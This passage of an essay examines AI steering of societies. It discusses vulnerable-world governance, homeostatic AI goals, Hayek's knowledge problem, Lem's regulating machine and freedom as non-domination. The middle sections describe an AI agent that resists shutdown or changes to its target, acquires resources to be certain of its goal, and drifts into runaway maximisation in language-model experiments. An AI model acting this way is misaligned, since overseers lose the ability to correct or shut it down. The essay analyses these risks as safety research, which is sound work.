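The strength of the argument also depends on whether the urn holds a black ball. Bostrom regards this as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, is more worried. He expects somebody eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that let a small group do catastrophic damage, and he thinks superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner.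 He acknowledges that much of this rests on intuition. Physicists and chemists, who have a sense of how much undiscovered potential matter holds, may find it easier to believe than economists do. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

History cannot settle the matter, since a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would probably not have survived. Nielsen distinguishes recipes that would be ruinous whatever anyone did from those that are dangerous only to the unprepared. A virus, for example, is harmless to an immune population. If most recipes are of the second kind, vaccines and air filters could provide much of the protection that Bostrom expects from surveillance.

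### Time to think before irreversible choices

The case for a stable world is partly that it prevents disaster and partly that it gives humanity time to decide what kind of future it wants. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first bring the risk of its own destruction down to a low level and keep it there, then take as long as it needs for a "Long Reflection" on that question. The philosopher William MacAskill takes up the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He imagines a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people can debate what a good life and a good society would be.

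The argument is that some choices, such as how to settle other star systems or whether to hand power to AI, may be impossible to take back. Past generations were badly wrong about slavery, among other things, and the present one is probably wrong about something too. If the future could last millions of years, delaying such choices by even a few centuries would lose little by comparison and might prevent a permanent mistake.

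This reflection requires a world that avoids catastrophes while opinions continue to change, so a steering system that kept public opinion calm and constant would defeat the purpose of the reflection. MacAskill also describes a "lock-in paradox", where lock-in means that a society's values or institutions become very hard to change. To keep the future open, people may have to make some institutions permanent, such as protections for free debate, and they could choose the wrong ones.

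In his more recent work, MacAskill expects less from reflection alone. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to agree on the right values and act on them, even in favourable conditions. They see more promise in bargains between groups that want different things, though these could also fail. MacAskill has also adopted the word "viatopia" for a society that is on course for a very good future without having decided which one. If agreement is unlikely, a pause cannot guarantee a good outcome, but it could still be worthwhile because bargaining requires several groups to survive with some power of their own.

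Both versions leave open who would enforce the pause. A state or company that went ahead while the others deliberated might gain an unbeatable lead, so somebody would have to stop it. The case for reflection therefore depends on the same strong global governance that Bostrom describes.

### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan had already explained what could go wrong with that remedy in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed course after their founding leaders died and less committed successors took over. People living under these regimes could also compare them with freer and richer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no better-off neighbours, and new technology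 might help it detect dissent and choose loyal successors.

Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5 percent, which he acknowledged was a guess. His more useful point is that fear of other catastrophes could persuade people to build a world government, so that trying to prevent one disaster causes another. AI would increase this danger in a way not seen in his historical cases. Every past dictator depended on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order, and an automated system would need far fewer of them.

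Bostrom concedes most of this. He writes that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people who know they are on record may become bland and guarded. He also writes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a regime with a pernicious ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He accepts that a surveillance system kept on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intend to use it. As a partial safeguard, he suggests a design that works only if several independent parties give permission. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks, though some readers treat the paper as a plea for a surveillance state.

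Since the estimates of both dangers are guesses, it seems sensible to look for measures that reduce one without adding much to the other. Bostrom lists several. A few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own machine. Governments could track key laboratory equipment and check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous pathogens. None of these measures requires people to wear cameras. But he points out that they cover only the dangers somebody has already thought of.

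### Goals that can be satisfied

The other safety argument starts from the familiar fear that an AI told to make paperclips would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, because no number of them would be enough to meet its goal. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas (2024) argues that living things are different. An animal needs food, but too much harms it, and no amount of food makes up for a lack of water. He proposes giving AI systems set-point goals, which are met at a target value and missed when there is too little or too much.

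In his essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas describes such a goal as a loss, a score that the agent tries to keep low. It is a weighted sum of squared deviations:

L = w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …

Here x is the actual level of each need, s is its set-point, and w is its weight, or importance. Suppose an agent looks after food and water, each with a set-point of 10 and a weight of 1. An agent that maximises the total is indifferent between 20 units of food with no water and 10 units of each, because both add up to 20. The set-point agent gives the first a loss of 10² + 10² = 200 and the second a loss of 0. The maximiser would prefer 30 units of food with no water to either of these, while the set-point agent would give it a loss of 20² + 10² = 500.

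Part of this advantage comes from diminishing returns, which don't require a set-point. A maximiser that valued each extra unit less than the one before would also choose 10 of each over 20 of one and none of the other. But it would still prefer 100 of each to 10, and 1,000 to 100, because only a set-point makes an agent stop seeking more.

Pihlakas expects that a homeostatic agent could rest once it had made its 100 paperclips. It would have little reason to go to extremes on one goal, because that would pull it off target on the others. He also thinks it would accept correction more easily, since it would expect people to change its set-points from time to time. As evidence, he cites his 15 years of using this approach in software that plans work schedules. That is a narrow use, and scheduling software has no means of resisting its operators.

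Applied to a society, the squared formula would also penalise exceeding a target as much as falling short of it. If the employment target is 95 percent, a rate of 97 scores as badly as one of 93, so the system could improve its score by putting people out of work. For many social goods, setting a minimum instead, such as Cannon's minimum of food and shelter, would avoid this.

### Can language models hold a set-point?

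An AI system may not follow a goal in practice even when the goal can be written as a formula. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations. Each model went through ten trials of 100 steps. At every step it received the rules, the full history and its latest scores, and it replied with one or two whole numbers.

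In the easiest simulation, the model had to keep a single level near a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and the level then changed randomly by between −5 and +3 units, falling by one on average. There was no penalty within 10 units of the target, but beyond that the penalty was 10 points for every unit of distance from the target, so a level 15 units too high lost the model 150 points per step. The model could not remove units, so an excess could shrink only through the random changes. It also received one point for each unit it added.

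Both models largely managed this. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a plainer summary of the same tests by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that both failed systematically when they had two independent levels to look after. The models pushed one level far above its range, and one model began to add more at each step than at the one before. Sometimes they neglected the other level. In many trials the models did well for tens of steps before they failed, and they usually did not recover, although some trials succeeded to the end.

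The remaining simulations gave similar results. In one, the models harvested a renewable resource capped at 20 units. A full stock can supply five units at every step indefinitely, but an emptied stock grows back by only one. One model took too little and fell into a repetitive pattern, while the other took too much, though it never exhausted the resource. In the last simulation, the models had to divide up to ten units a step between two goals with diminishing returns, and they often put everything into one goal. An explicit hint to balance the two helped considerably but did not eliminate the failures.

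Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models can drift toward maximising a single quantity even when both the rules and the scores discourage it. The one point awarded for each unit added may have encouraged this, but it cannot justify the models' choices when the penalties exceeded a hundred points a step. They also consider whether the models were copying their own recent answers instead of working through the task. They identified the patterns by reading logs by hand, so the study is better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they occur. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

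Newer models seem to hold to a goal better, but they can still pick up drift from a weaker agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which language models had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. Maximising profit is not a set-point goal, so the result bears only on whether a model sticks to its instructions. The result would still matter for a steering system that ran for decades, because each new model would probably inherit the records of the one before.

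### The trouble with wanting to be sure

A model that passed all of these tests could still be dangerous, because hitting a target and being sure of hitting it are different things. When chance disturbs a level, the expected squared deviation has two parts:

expected loss = (average level − set-point)² + variance

Suppose the agent's target is 10 units of food, and its supply averages exactly 10 but swings 3 units up or down. Because the average is on target, the expected loss equals the variance, which is 9. If the agent builds a larger store and cuts the swings to 1 unit, the loss falls to 1. Guarding the store can lower the loss a little further, and removing whatever causes the swings can lower it further still. Giving the agent an acceptable band instead of an exact target reduces this incentive, but some chance of leaving the band always remains. Bostrom made a similar point in his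 earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that had to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain of its count, so it might keep acquiring resources to check.

Pihlakas concedes that accumulating money and guarding against future risks can remain unbounded aims. He proposes limiting the agent's precautions as well, and adding goals such as having little impact, keeping people's options open and being agreeable to its operators. These would probably help, but somebody has to specify them correctly, and much of the safety would then come from the added goals rather than the set-points.

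A switched-off agent cannot correct its food level, so shutdown usually increases its loss. If operators plan to lower the target from 10 to 6, an agent that evaluates the future by its present target expects a loss of 16. It will accept the change only if its designers have made it evaluate the future by whatever target people set later, which the squared formula does not require.

The objection is much weaker against simple systems. A thermostat does not plan, so it never tries to secure its electricity supply. An agent that looks only one day ahead and is penalised for effort would soon find that extra precautions were not worth taking. The danger grows with a system's foresight and power, and keeping a whole society stable for decades would require a lot of both.

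Most disturbances in a society are people's choices. Residents of the invented city leave their jobs to study, go on strike, or move away to be near a sick parent, and each choice changes the employment figure. The city's system could match this variety, as Ashby's law requires, by designing a better subsidy for every situation. It could also reduce the variety by making resignations expensive and moving posts about the strike down the news feed, which might be cheaper. An election that could change the 95 percent target would also count as a disturbance, unless the designers had taught the system to treat a new council's decision as an instruction.

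## The argument that no controller can know enough about a society

Cannon's economic authority, Dubarle's governing machine and the steering system of the invented city would all need to know a great deal about the people they regulated. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority could know enough, and others have since extended his argument to computers and AI. AI is removing part of the obstacle, the labour of reading, remembering and calculating, but unwritten knowledge and conflicting aims are harder problems.

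### The man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) answered the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had argued that a socialist planning board could run an economy as efficiently as markets do. Hayek conceded that if one mind had all the facts about resources, techniques and people's wants, finding the best use of everything would be a matter of pure logic. But he objected that these facts never come together in one mind. Millions of people each hold a few of them, often incomplete and contradictory.

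Much of what people know concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers, and an estate agent knows which properties are available this week. Such knowledge is not scientific, and most of it soon goes out of date. It is useful only if the people who have it can act on it or willingly help whoever does.

Collecting more statistics does not solve the problem, because statisticians produce totals by treating different things as the same. Suppose the invented city counts 400 vacant flats. Some are damp, some are an hour from the nearest bus, and one owner is keeping a flat for a nephew. A planner who knows only the total cannot match families to flats. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make such decisions.

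The man on the spot knows little about events elsewhere, but Hayek thought this person could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, the substitutes become more expensive, and the effect spreads through the economy even though hardly anybody knows about the mine. Hayek compared each producer to an engineer who watches a few dials.

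He also argued that national totals look so steady because people keep goods flowing with small daily adjustments, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A steering system would be wrong to treat a smooth employment chart as a sign of a simple society, and the chart might not stay smooth if the system's incentives hindered those adjustments.

Readers often credit the 1945 essay with also making the point that some knowledge cannot be put into words. A foreman, for example, may hear that a machine is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound. Hayek came close to saying this when he observed that people constantly follow customs and rules whose meaning they do not understand. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi later gave the idea its best-known form, that we know more than we can tell.

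This argument applies most strongly to a board that issues detailed orders. The invented city's hiring subsidy changes one price and leaves firms to decide whom to hire, so it uses local knowledge much as a market does. Feedback also reduces how much a controller needs to know. A thermostat works without information about why a room is cold, just as a user of tin does not need to know about the mine. But a regulator still has to choose a response that works, and the right choice often depends on the cause. If jobs are going unfilled because a bus route has closed, a larger subsidy will mostly waste money.

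Since the first computers were built, supporters of planning have cited them in reply. Lange wrote in the 1960s that the market could be seen as a pre-electronic computing device, and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later answered Hayek directly in *Information and Economics: A Critique of Hayek*. Faster computers do meet the objection that an economy has too many equations to solve, but Hayek had already set that objection aside when he granted that the problem would be one of logic if somebody had the facts.

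### Wiener's short runs

Norbert Wiener disagreed with the planners, even though they were borrowing his ideas. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to apply cybernetics to the social problems of the day, but he declined in *Cybernetics* (1948). He was surprised by how few efficient homeostatic processes the body politic has, and he thought his friends' hopes were false.

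Wiener did not share Hayek's admiration for markets either. In game theory, a contest among many clever and ruthless players usually has no stable outcome, because they form alliances and then betray them. Wiener saw the same pattern in business cycles, revolutions and wars. He admitted that such players are an abstraction. The argument fits a few large firms better than thousands of small shops, which cannot easily form alliances. Still, the 1930s gave people who lived through them reason to doubt that prices alone keep an economy steady.

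Wiener found homeostasis in small, close-knit communities, where people who cheat their neighbours have to go on living among them. In large societies, wealth and anonymity shield people from that pressure. He thought control of the means of communication was the most important force against social stability, because newspapers and radio stations belonged to people already competing for money and power. He compared those who hoped for a social regulator to mice who want a bell on the cat, and asked who would stop ruthless people from taking over the regulator.

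He argued that good social statistics need long runs of data collected under nearly constant conditions, which society seldom provides. For example, he saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap. Lengthening a series helps only if conditions stay the same, just as a larger lens gives a sharper image only if the glass is even throughout.

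Forty years of weekly employment figures for a city come to 2,080 readings. If a new industry or technology changes the city's economy every five years, at most the last 260 readings describe the city as it is now. A modern system could partly make up for this by observing a million residents at once, which would reveal a good deal about how individuals respond to a subsidy. It would help less with rare events that affect everybody, such as a bank failure, because a million people's reactions to the same failure are still evidence about only one event.

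Wiener added that observers of a society disturb what they study. An investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the market, whereas an astronomer does not move the stars. A system that steers a society disturbs it deliberately, so the data it has to learn from include the effects of its own past interventions.

### Summaries, and whom they favour

Hayek's complaint about statistics applies to every large institution. A census reduces people to categories, a poll reduces opinions to percentages, and a price reduces everything that affects the supply of tin to one number. Complexity scientists call such a summary a coarse-graining, a description that drops most of the detail so that people can use the rest.

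The political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why institutions depend on summaries. People can compare only a few options, remember only so much and give each decision only limited time. They therefore "satisfice", settling for an option that is good enough. Bureaucracies and markets let many people with these limits handle a problem too large for any one of them. Social scientists who follow Simon group AI with bureaucracies and markets. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, and a recommendation system condenses each viewer into a list of numbers. On this view, AI brings new summaries with new blind spots, and the useful question is how these interact with the blind spots that institutions already have.

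Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, point out that machine learning throws away far less information than a paper bureaucracy does. Netflix, for example, sorts viewers into more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and reassigns them as their habits change. Such systems can also absorb some unspoken knowledge, as when they imitate a musician's style that nobody has put into rules.

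But a summary also affects who gets what, as the historian William Cronon showed in his study of nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers could trade wheat without inspecting it because the market sorted it into a few grades. Suppose the top grade required wheat to be 95 percent clean. A farmer whose wheat was 94 percent clean would receive the lower price. The owner of the grain elevator could then mix that wheat with an equal amount at 97 percent to get 95.5 percent, and sell all of it as top grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grades looked like a technical matter.

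Modern classifications can be harder still to contest. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, and anyone could see the boundary on a map. Later they scored individuals, and some lenders now use signals as faint as the average charge of an applicant's phone battery. Farrell and Fourcade argue that people can contest a category only if they know it exists. This is a problem of knowledge as well as fairness, because complaints are one of the main ways an institution learns that its categories are wrong.

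### Aims with no common measure

Even with perfect information, a steering system would face choices that calculation alone cannot settle. Suppose the invented city has two workable policies. Under the first, 95 percent of the workforce has jobs and rents rise by 6 percent. Under the second, 93 percent has jobs and rents rise by 2 percent. The first is better if a point of employment is worth more than two points of rent, and the second is better if it is worth less. An optimiser can find both policies and discard any that are worse on both counts, but it cannot discover how much weight jobs should have relative to rents, so somebody has to decide that.

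Simon, Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson described government agencies with conflicting aims in their 1950 textbook *Public Administration*. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, was supposed to revive the economy and give the unemployed immediate help, but a project that served one aim well might serve the other badly. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to divide materials between the armed forces and civilians. Officials at every level faced such conflicts and often revised their aims as they worked.

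Charles Lindblom, another political scientist, concluded that orders from the top are the visible part of co-ordination, but that most of it happens through what he called mutual adjustment. In the invented city, the housing office might postpone a demolition because the school next door has nowhere else to put its pupils, and the schools office might give up part of a playground in return. The two offices could do this without telling the mayor or agreeing on how many flats a classroom is worth.

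In *Digital Twins*, a study of detailed computer models of real systems, Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo (2022) reach a similar view from engineering. They argue that a single score such as profit is usually enough to run a factory but not a society, which is why economists no longer think income per head is an adequate measure of a society's success.

A language model can propose a compromise between jobs and rents, and its reasons may be better than a tired official's, but the compromise is hard to check. Engineers can improve a model's forecasts by comparing them with what happened, but they can only test a compromise by asking whether people accept it, and the result depends on whom they ask. Human officials have no formula for this either, so the argument does not show that they would choose better than an AI. It shows that a more powerful optimiser would not settle the political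 question of how to weigh jobs against rents.

### An administration without human limits

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) draw the opposite lesson from Simon in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. If bureaucracies take their form because people have short memories and little time, then AI without those limits could run them differently. They consider the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

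They describe two possible designs. In one, an agency becomes a "single, vast, AGI system" that copies itself to handle many cases at once and shares what each copy learns. In the other, separate AI agents fill the posts of an ordinary bureaucracy and apply its rules faster and more consistently than people do. They also expect agents to learn unwritten knowledge by working alongside staff.

A network of local AI agents that share information is a better answer to Hayek than a faster central computer would be. Hayek assumed that knowledge had to travel from the man on the spot to a central planning board, and that most of it would be lost on the way. An AI agent in every housing office could talk to each tenant, look at each damp wall and act immediately, with access to everything the other agents had found. Language models can already connect records that no official would have read together,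 such as field reports in one state and survey data in another.

A more capable system can also correct an unfair summary. Bullock and colleagues give the example of American tax audits, where an automated system selected poor families who claimed a tax credit, partly because their returns were simple enough for its rules to process. The burden fell heavily on Black single mothers. A system able to understand complicated returns could also examine those of the rich.

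They acknowledge that cheap monitoring could lead to "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every minor offence. Drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and police ignore it. When Tesla programmed its cars to do the same, the American road safety regulator had the company recall the software. Laws that rely on such leniency would become oppressive if a machine applied them to everybody. More seriously, an AGI administration that people could control would tend to place decisions in very few hands, which they consider incompatible with a free society. They also see the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI could hide their activities and leave the state too weak to govern.

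Critics in Simon's tradition object that this picture treats bureaucracy as a chain of command that garbles instructions. If Lindblom was right, much of this apparent garbling is local officials making instructions workable. A perfectly obedient administration would lose those corrections, unless its designers let the agents bargain and object as officials do.

### How well AI predicts people

A controller might need less local knowledge if it could predict how people would respond. Researchers have tested such predictions on surveys and experiments, but not on a society that a controller continuously steers.

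In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, short descriptions of real Americans and asked how each had voted. Its answers matched between 85 and 89 percent of the votes that people reported in three presidential elections. It did much worse with independents who leaned toward neither party. In a city of a million voters, 89 percent accuracy means 110,000 mistakes. If the mistakes favour each side equally, they cancel out and the predicted total is still right, but they would not cancel out for a system that set a separate incentive for each resident.

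Predicting a response to something new is closer to what steering requires. In a 2024 preprint, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate participants who had read different messages, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, so the predictions accounted for about 72 percent of the variation between effects. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies that the model could not have seen in training. *Nature* published the team's work in 2026 under the title *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*.

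A high correlation does not guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If three policies raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the true figure. Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou found a bias of this kind in 2025, when they repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but tended to exaggerate them. In 68 to 83 percent of the cases where the original studies had found no effect, the models produced one. A government that relied on these models would probably adopt many policies that have no effect.

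Other tests found that simulated people are too alike. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson reported in 2025 that language models understate the differences within identity groups. In the same year, Yuan Gao and colleagues had models play a simple money game in which each player has to guess how far ahead the other is thinking. Nearly every method they tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices.

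All of these studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so their error rates are probably out of date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events. If so, the claim that AI cannot forecast human affairs would apply equally to the best human forecasters.

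Forecasting an event is still different from knowing what a new policy would change. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about LLMs. A simulated city could have the right proportions of renters, jobseekers and angry voters and still respond to a subsidy differently from the real city. Interactions between people also make outcomes hard to predict. Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo note that the same volume of traffic may flow freely or jam, depending on small chance variations in how closely the cars bunch together. Even a model of every driver would not predict which would happen. Yet cars that adjust their speed to the vehicle in front can dissolve a jam without any central control, so it is sometimes possible to improve a system without being able to predict it.

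### What nobody has recorded

Some knowledge about a society is unrecorded only because nobody has asked for it. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The model matched about 69 percent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85 percent as well as they did. Given only demographic details, it did 71 percent as well. The interviews therefore captured a good deal that ordinary records miss. However, the participants were volunteers, and residents would have reasons to be less candid if they knew that their answers would set their subsidies or rents.

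At first, only a few people know about a new problem. The political scientist Daniel Berliner argued in 2024 that governments consult the public partly to hear about things they had not thought of, and that AI is poor at finding such things. Software that sorts 50,000 comments into themes will report what many people said, but it may bury the one comment about a new fault in a bridge. In 2019, Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein made the related criticism that an official who meets an unusual case may rethink the rule, whereas a trained classifier applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with high confidence.

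These criticisms fit older software better than the models of late 2026, which can read every comment separately, explain why a case does not fit a rule, and solve problems unlike any in their training data. A government could ask a model for the strangest comments instead of the most common themes. It would then have to decide which to believe, and the model's intelligence is of limited help when most strange reports are mistakes and nobody has yet inspected the bridge.

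Some facts also do not exist until somebody makes a choice. A resident may not know whether she would move across the city for a better job until a firm offers her one, and her answer may depend on her mother's health that month. The city could learn her answer by watching what she decides. But if its system has already arranged her rent and news feed so that she will accept, the city will learn only that the arrangement worked, and not what she would have chosen without it.

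## The argument that a steered people does not govern itself

Suppose the resident whose rent and news feed the city arranged is pleased with her new job, her mother has a good nurse, 95 percent of the workforce is employed, and everyone at city hall meant well. Hayek's and Wiener's doubts about knowledge would then be wrong, at least in this city. Some critics would still object that the residents have lost something, because they no longer decide together how to live.

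### Lem's black boxes

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem took the idea of an automatically regulated society seriously before he rejected it. *Summa Technologiae* (Lem, 1964) starts from the fact that most people use devices they do not understand, such as lifts, though somebody understands them. Lem expected cybernetics to produce "black boxes", machines that reliably turn inputs into suitable outputs by a method that not even their designers know. He did not find this absurd, because the human brain is such a device. A man can jump a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics. Lem thought only a machine of this kind could be complex enough to regulate an economy.

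Lem tested the idea on Stafford Beer's proposal, made some years before the Chilean project, to give a steel mill an electronic "brain" that would keep it in equilibrium while wages, coal prices and demand changed. Lem wondered whether the brain should bankrupt a competitor if it could, and what it should do if nobody needed steel any more. Beer left such questions to a board of owners above the brain. Lem replied that the brain would still routinely make moral decisions, for example by laying off workers. The mill would not regulate itself if the brain had to ask the board every time, but a brain that did not have to ask would affect people's lives in ways its designers had not foreseen. Adding labour law to its program would protect the workers but might shift the harm to competitors or foreign producers.

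Lem then imagined one black box in charge of a whole economy. It forecasts that population growth will lower living standards, and it receives data on a harmless chemical that cuts the days on which women can conceive from over a hundred a year to just a few. The obvious move is to add the chemical secretly to the drinking water. But the designers have made the machine publish its plans and given a human board the power to stop it, and the board uses that power.

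Later in Lem's example, the machine finds that births fall where people take a certain drug against tooth decay. The drug causes a mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which is caused by a drug against baldness. The machine has no data on genes and reports only the correlation. The board's scientists test the tooth drug on animals and find no effect, because the animals have not taken the baldness drug, so the machine goes on promoting the tooth drug. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, but the country now has a population policy that no person chose.

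This thought experiment uses fanciful biology, and a modern AI system might well catch the tooth drug, because it could look for causes as well as correlations. Lem's problem with the board would remain, because the board must either stop the machine so often that little regulation is left or trust decisions it has not examined. Suppose the invented city's system makes 10,000 adjustments a week, and ten board members each work 40 hours and spend 15 minutes on each adjustment. If they divide the cases between them, they can examine 1,600, or 16 percent. Lem also doubted that anyone could say whose interests such a board would represent.

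Two of Lem's reasons for rejecting the machine apply even if it never makes a mistake. Citizens want to understand the society they belong to, whereas a part of a machine needs only the information for its own job. A society's goals also change, so a regulator that fits them at first may conflict with them a generation later. Lem wanted scientists to use black boxes to study societies, and people to keep making the decisions.

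### The people behind the machine

Dominique Dubarle feared that a governing machine would make the state an unbeatable player in every human game. Wiener (1950) quoted his article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, with less than a thousandth of a person's independence. He was more afraid that some people would use such machines to control the rest. He also feared that leaders might adopt, without any machine, political techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them.

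Wiener believed this had already begun. Both sides in the Cold War were applying game theory to military planning, and he called the result a kind of governing machine, made up of officials who followed a mechanical technique. He thought an army or a corporation that used people as cogs was a machine in every important respect.

Wiener's low opinion of machines is out of date, since AI systems can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. That adds a new danger to the one he described. It also makes more pressing his other complaint, that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano out of fascination with its mechanism, with no particular interest in the music. Wiener warned that a machine unable to learn would carry out its instructions literally, whatever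 the consequences, while one that could learn might make decisions its owners would never have accepted. In either case, the people who handed over the choice would still be responsible for it.

### Technique in place of agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed a similar complaint into a theory of politics in his 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*. He distinguished technical action, in which people choose effective means to a given end, from communicative action, in which they settle how to live together by giving one another reasons. A technical rule is good if it works, whereas a social norm needs the agreement of the people who live under it.

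Habermas thought that governments were increasingly treating questions of the second kind as questions of the first. They had come to see their task as preventing breakdowns and keeping the economy growing, which left the public with little to discuss. He described the logical end of this thinking as a society that stabilises itself as if by instinct, though he did not claim that anyone was achieving this or ever could.

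In the invented city, people who look after sick relatives might be angry that the employment figures ignore their work. The council could debate whether unpaid care should count, which would be politics. If the system instead detects the anger and calms the carers with a small payment, it has solved a technical problem. The carers may be glad of the money, but nobody has answered their claim that care is work.

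Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, uses Habermas's distinction to compare moral education with drugs that alter people's motives. A teacher must be ready to justify her teaching with reasons the pupil should accept, and the pupil may answer back and change the teacher's mind. A drug might have the same effect on the pupil's brain, but the pupil cannot reply to it. By this standard, the city's hiring subsidy is fairly innocent, because firms know about it and can argue against it, while quietly moving posts down a news feed is much closer to the drug.

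Habermas's line is hard to draw in practice. Nobody wants a public debate about every traffic light, and many people are content to let a central bank set interest rates. A legislature can also choose the goals and delegate the means, as Tim O'Reilly proposed. The objection is strongest where the delegated task includes managing what people think of the goals, since the system then affects the discussion that is supposed to guide it.

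### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to a power that can interfere at its own discretion, even if it never does. This is stricter than the usual view that someone is free if nobody interferes with them. As Sparrow explains, Pettit asks us to imagine a slave whose master could thwart all his plans but is too kind to do so. The slave lives as he likes, but most people would hesitate to call him free, because his living that way depends on his master's mood.

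Suppose the officials who run the city's system could cut any resident's subsidy or hide her posts, but for twenty years have used this power only to help. Nobody has interfered with a resident who has received only benefits, yet on Pettit's account the officials dominate her. She may avoid criticising the council because she knows that a critic could lose her subsidy, even though none ever has.

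A storm can ruin a farmer without dominating him, because domination involves somebody's will. So if a steering system followed fixed public rules, the masters would be whoever could rewrite the rules or make exceptions. An AI with wide discretion would be more like a master than a storm. Pettit thinks citizens remain free when they control the government's interference, so he does not regard all government as domination. Whether a benevolent regulator dominates people therefore depends largely on whether they can see what it does, contest it and change it.

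### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, devised a benevolent regulator that seems much harder to reject. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends the idea and describes the God Machine as a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter a thought within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It acts only when somebody is about to decide to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape, and it makes that person think better of it or forget the idea. It leaves petty theft alone, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build such a machine in the foreseeable future.

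Persson and Savulescu take part of their defence from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman does the right thing for her own good reasons. A mechanism in her brain, which she does not know about, would have forced the same decision if she had leaned the other way, but it never had to act. She seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else. They argue that a man who stays in a room because he wants to, not knowing that the door is locked, likewise stays freely. Their other argument concerns the victims. They agree with Ivan Karamazov, in Dostoevsky's novel, who refuses to accept that humanity's knowledge of good and evil could justify the torture of a child.

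John Harris, a British philosopher who had attacked the machine in an earlier book, answered that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) gives the example of a man who is proud of his freedom to travel but whose government has secretly cancelled his passport. He has lost that freedom even if he never goes to the airport. Harris also imagines seriously ill people who hoard painkillers so that they can choose when to die. If the machine swapped the pills for sugar, they would lose that choice, even if they died naturally without finding out. He adds that being good means choosing, on evidence and argument, not to do wrong, so a machine that makes wrongdoing impossible does not make anybody better.

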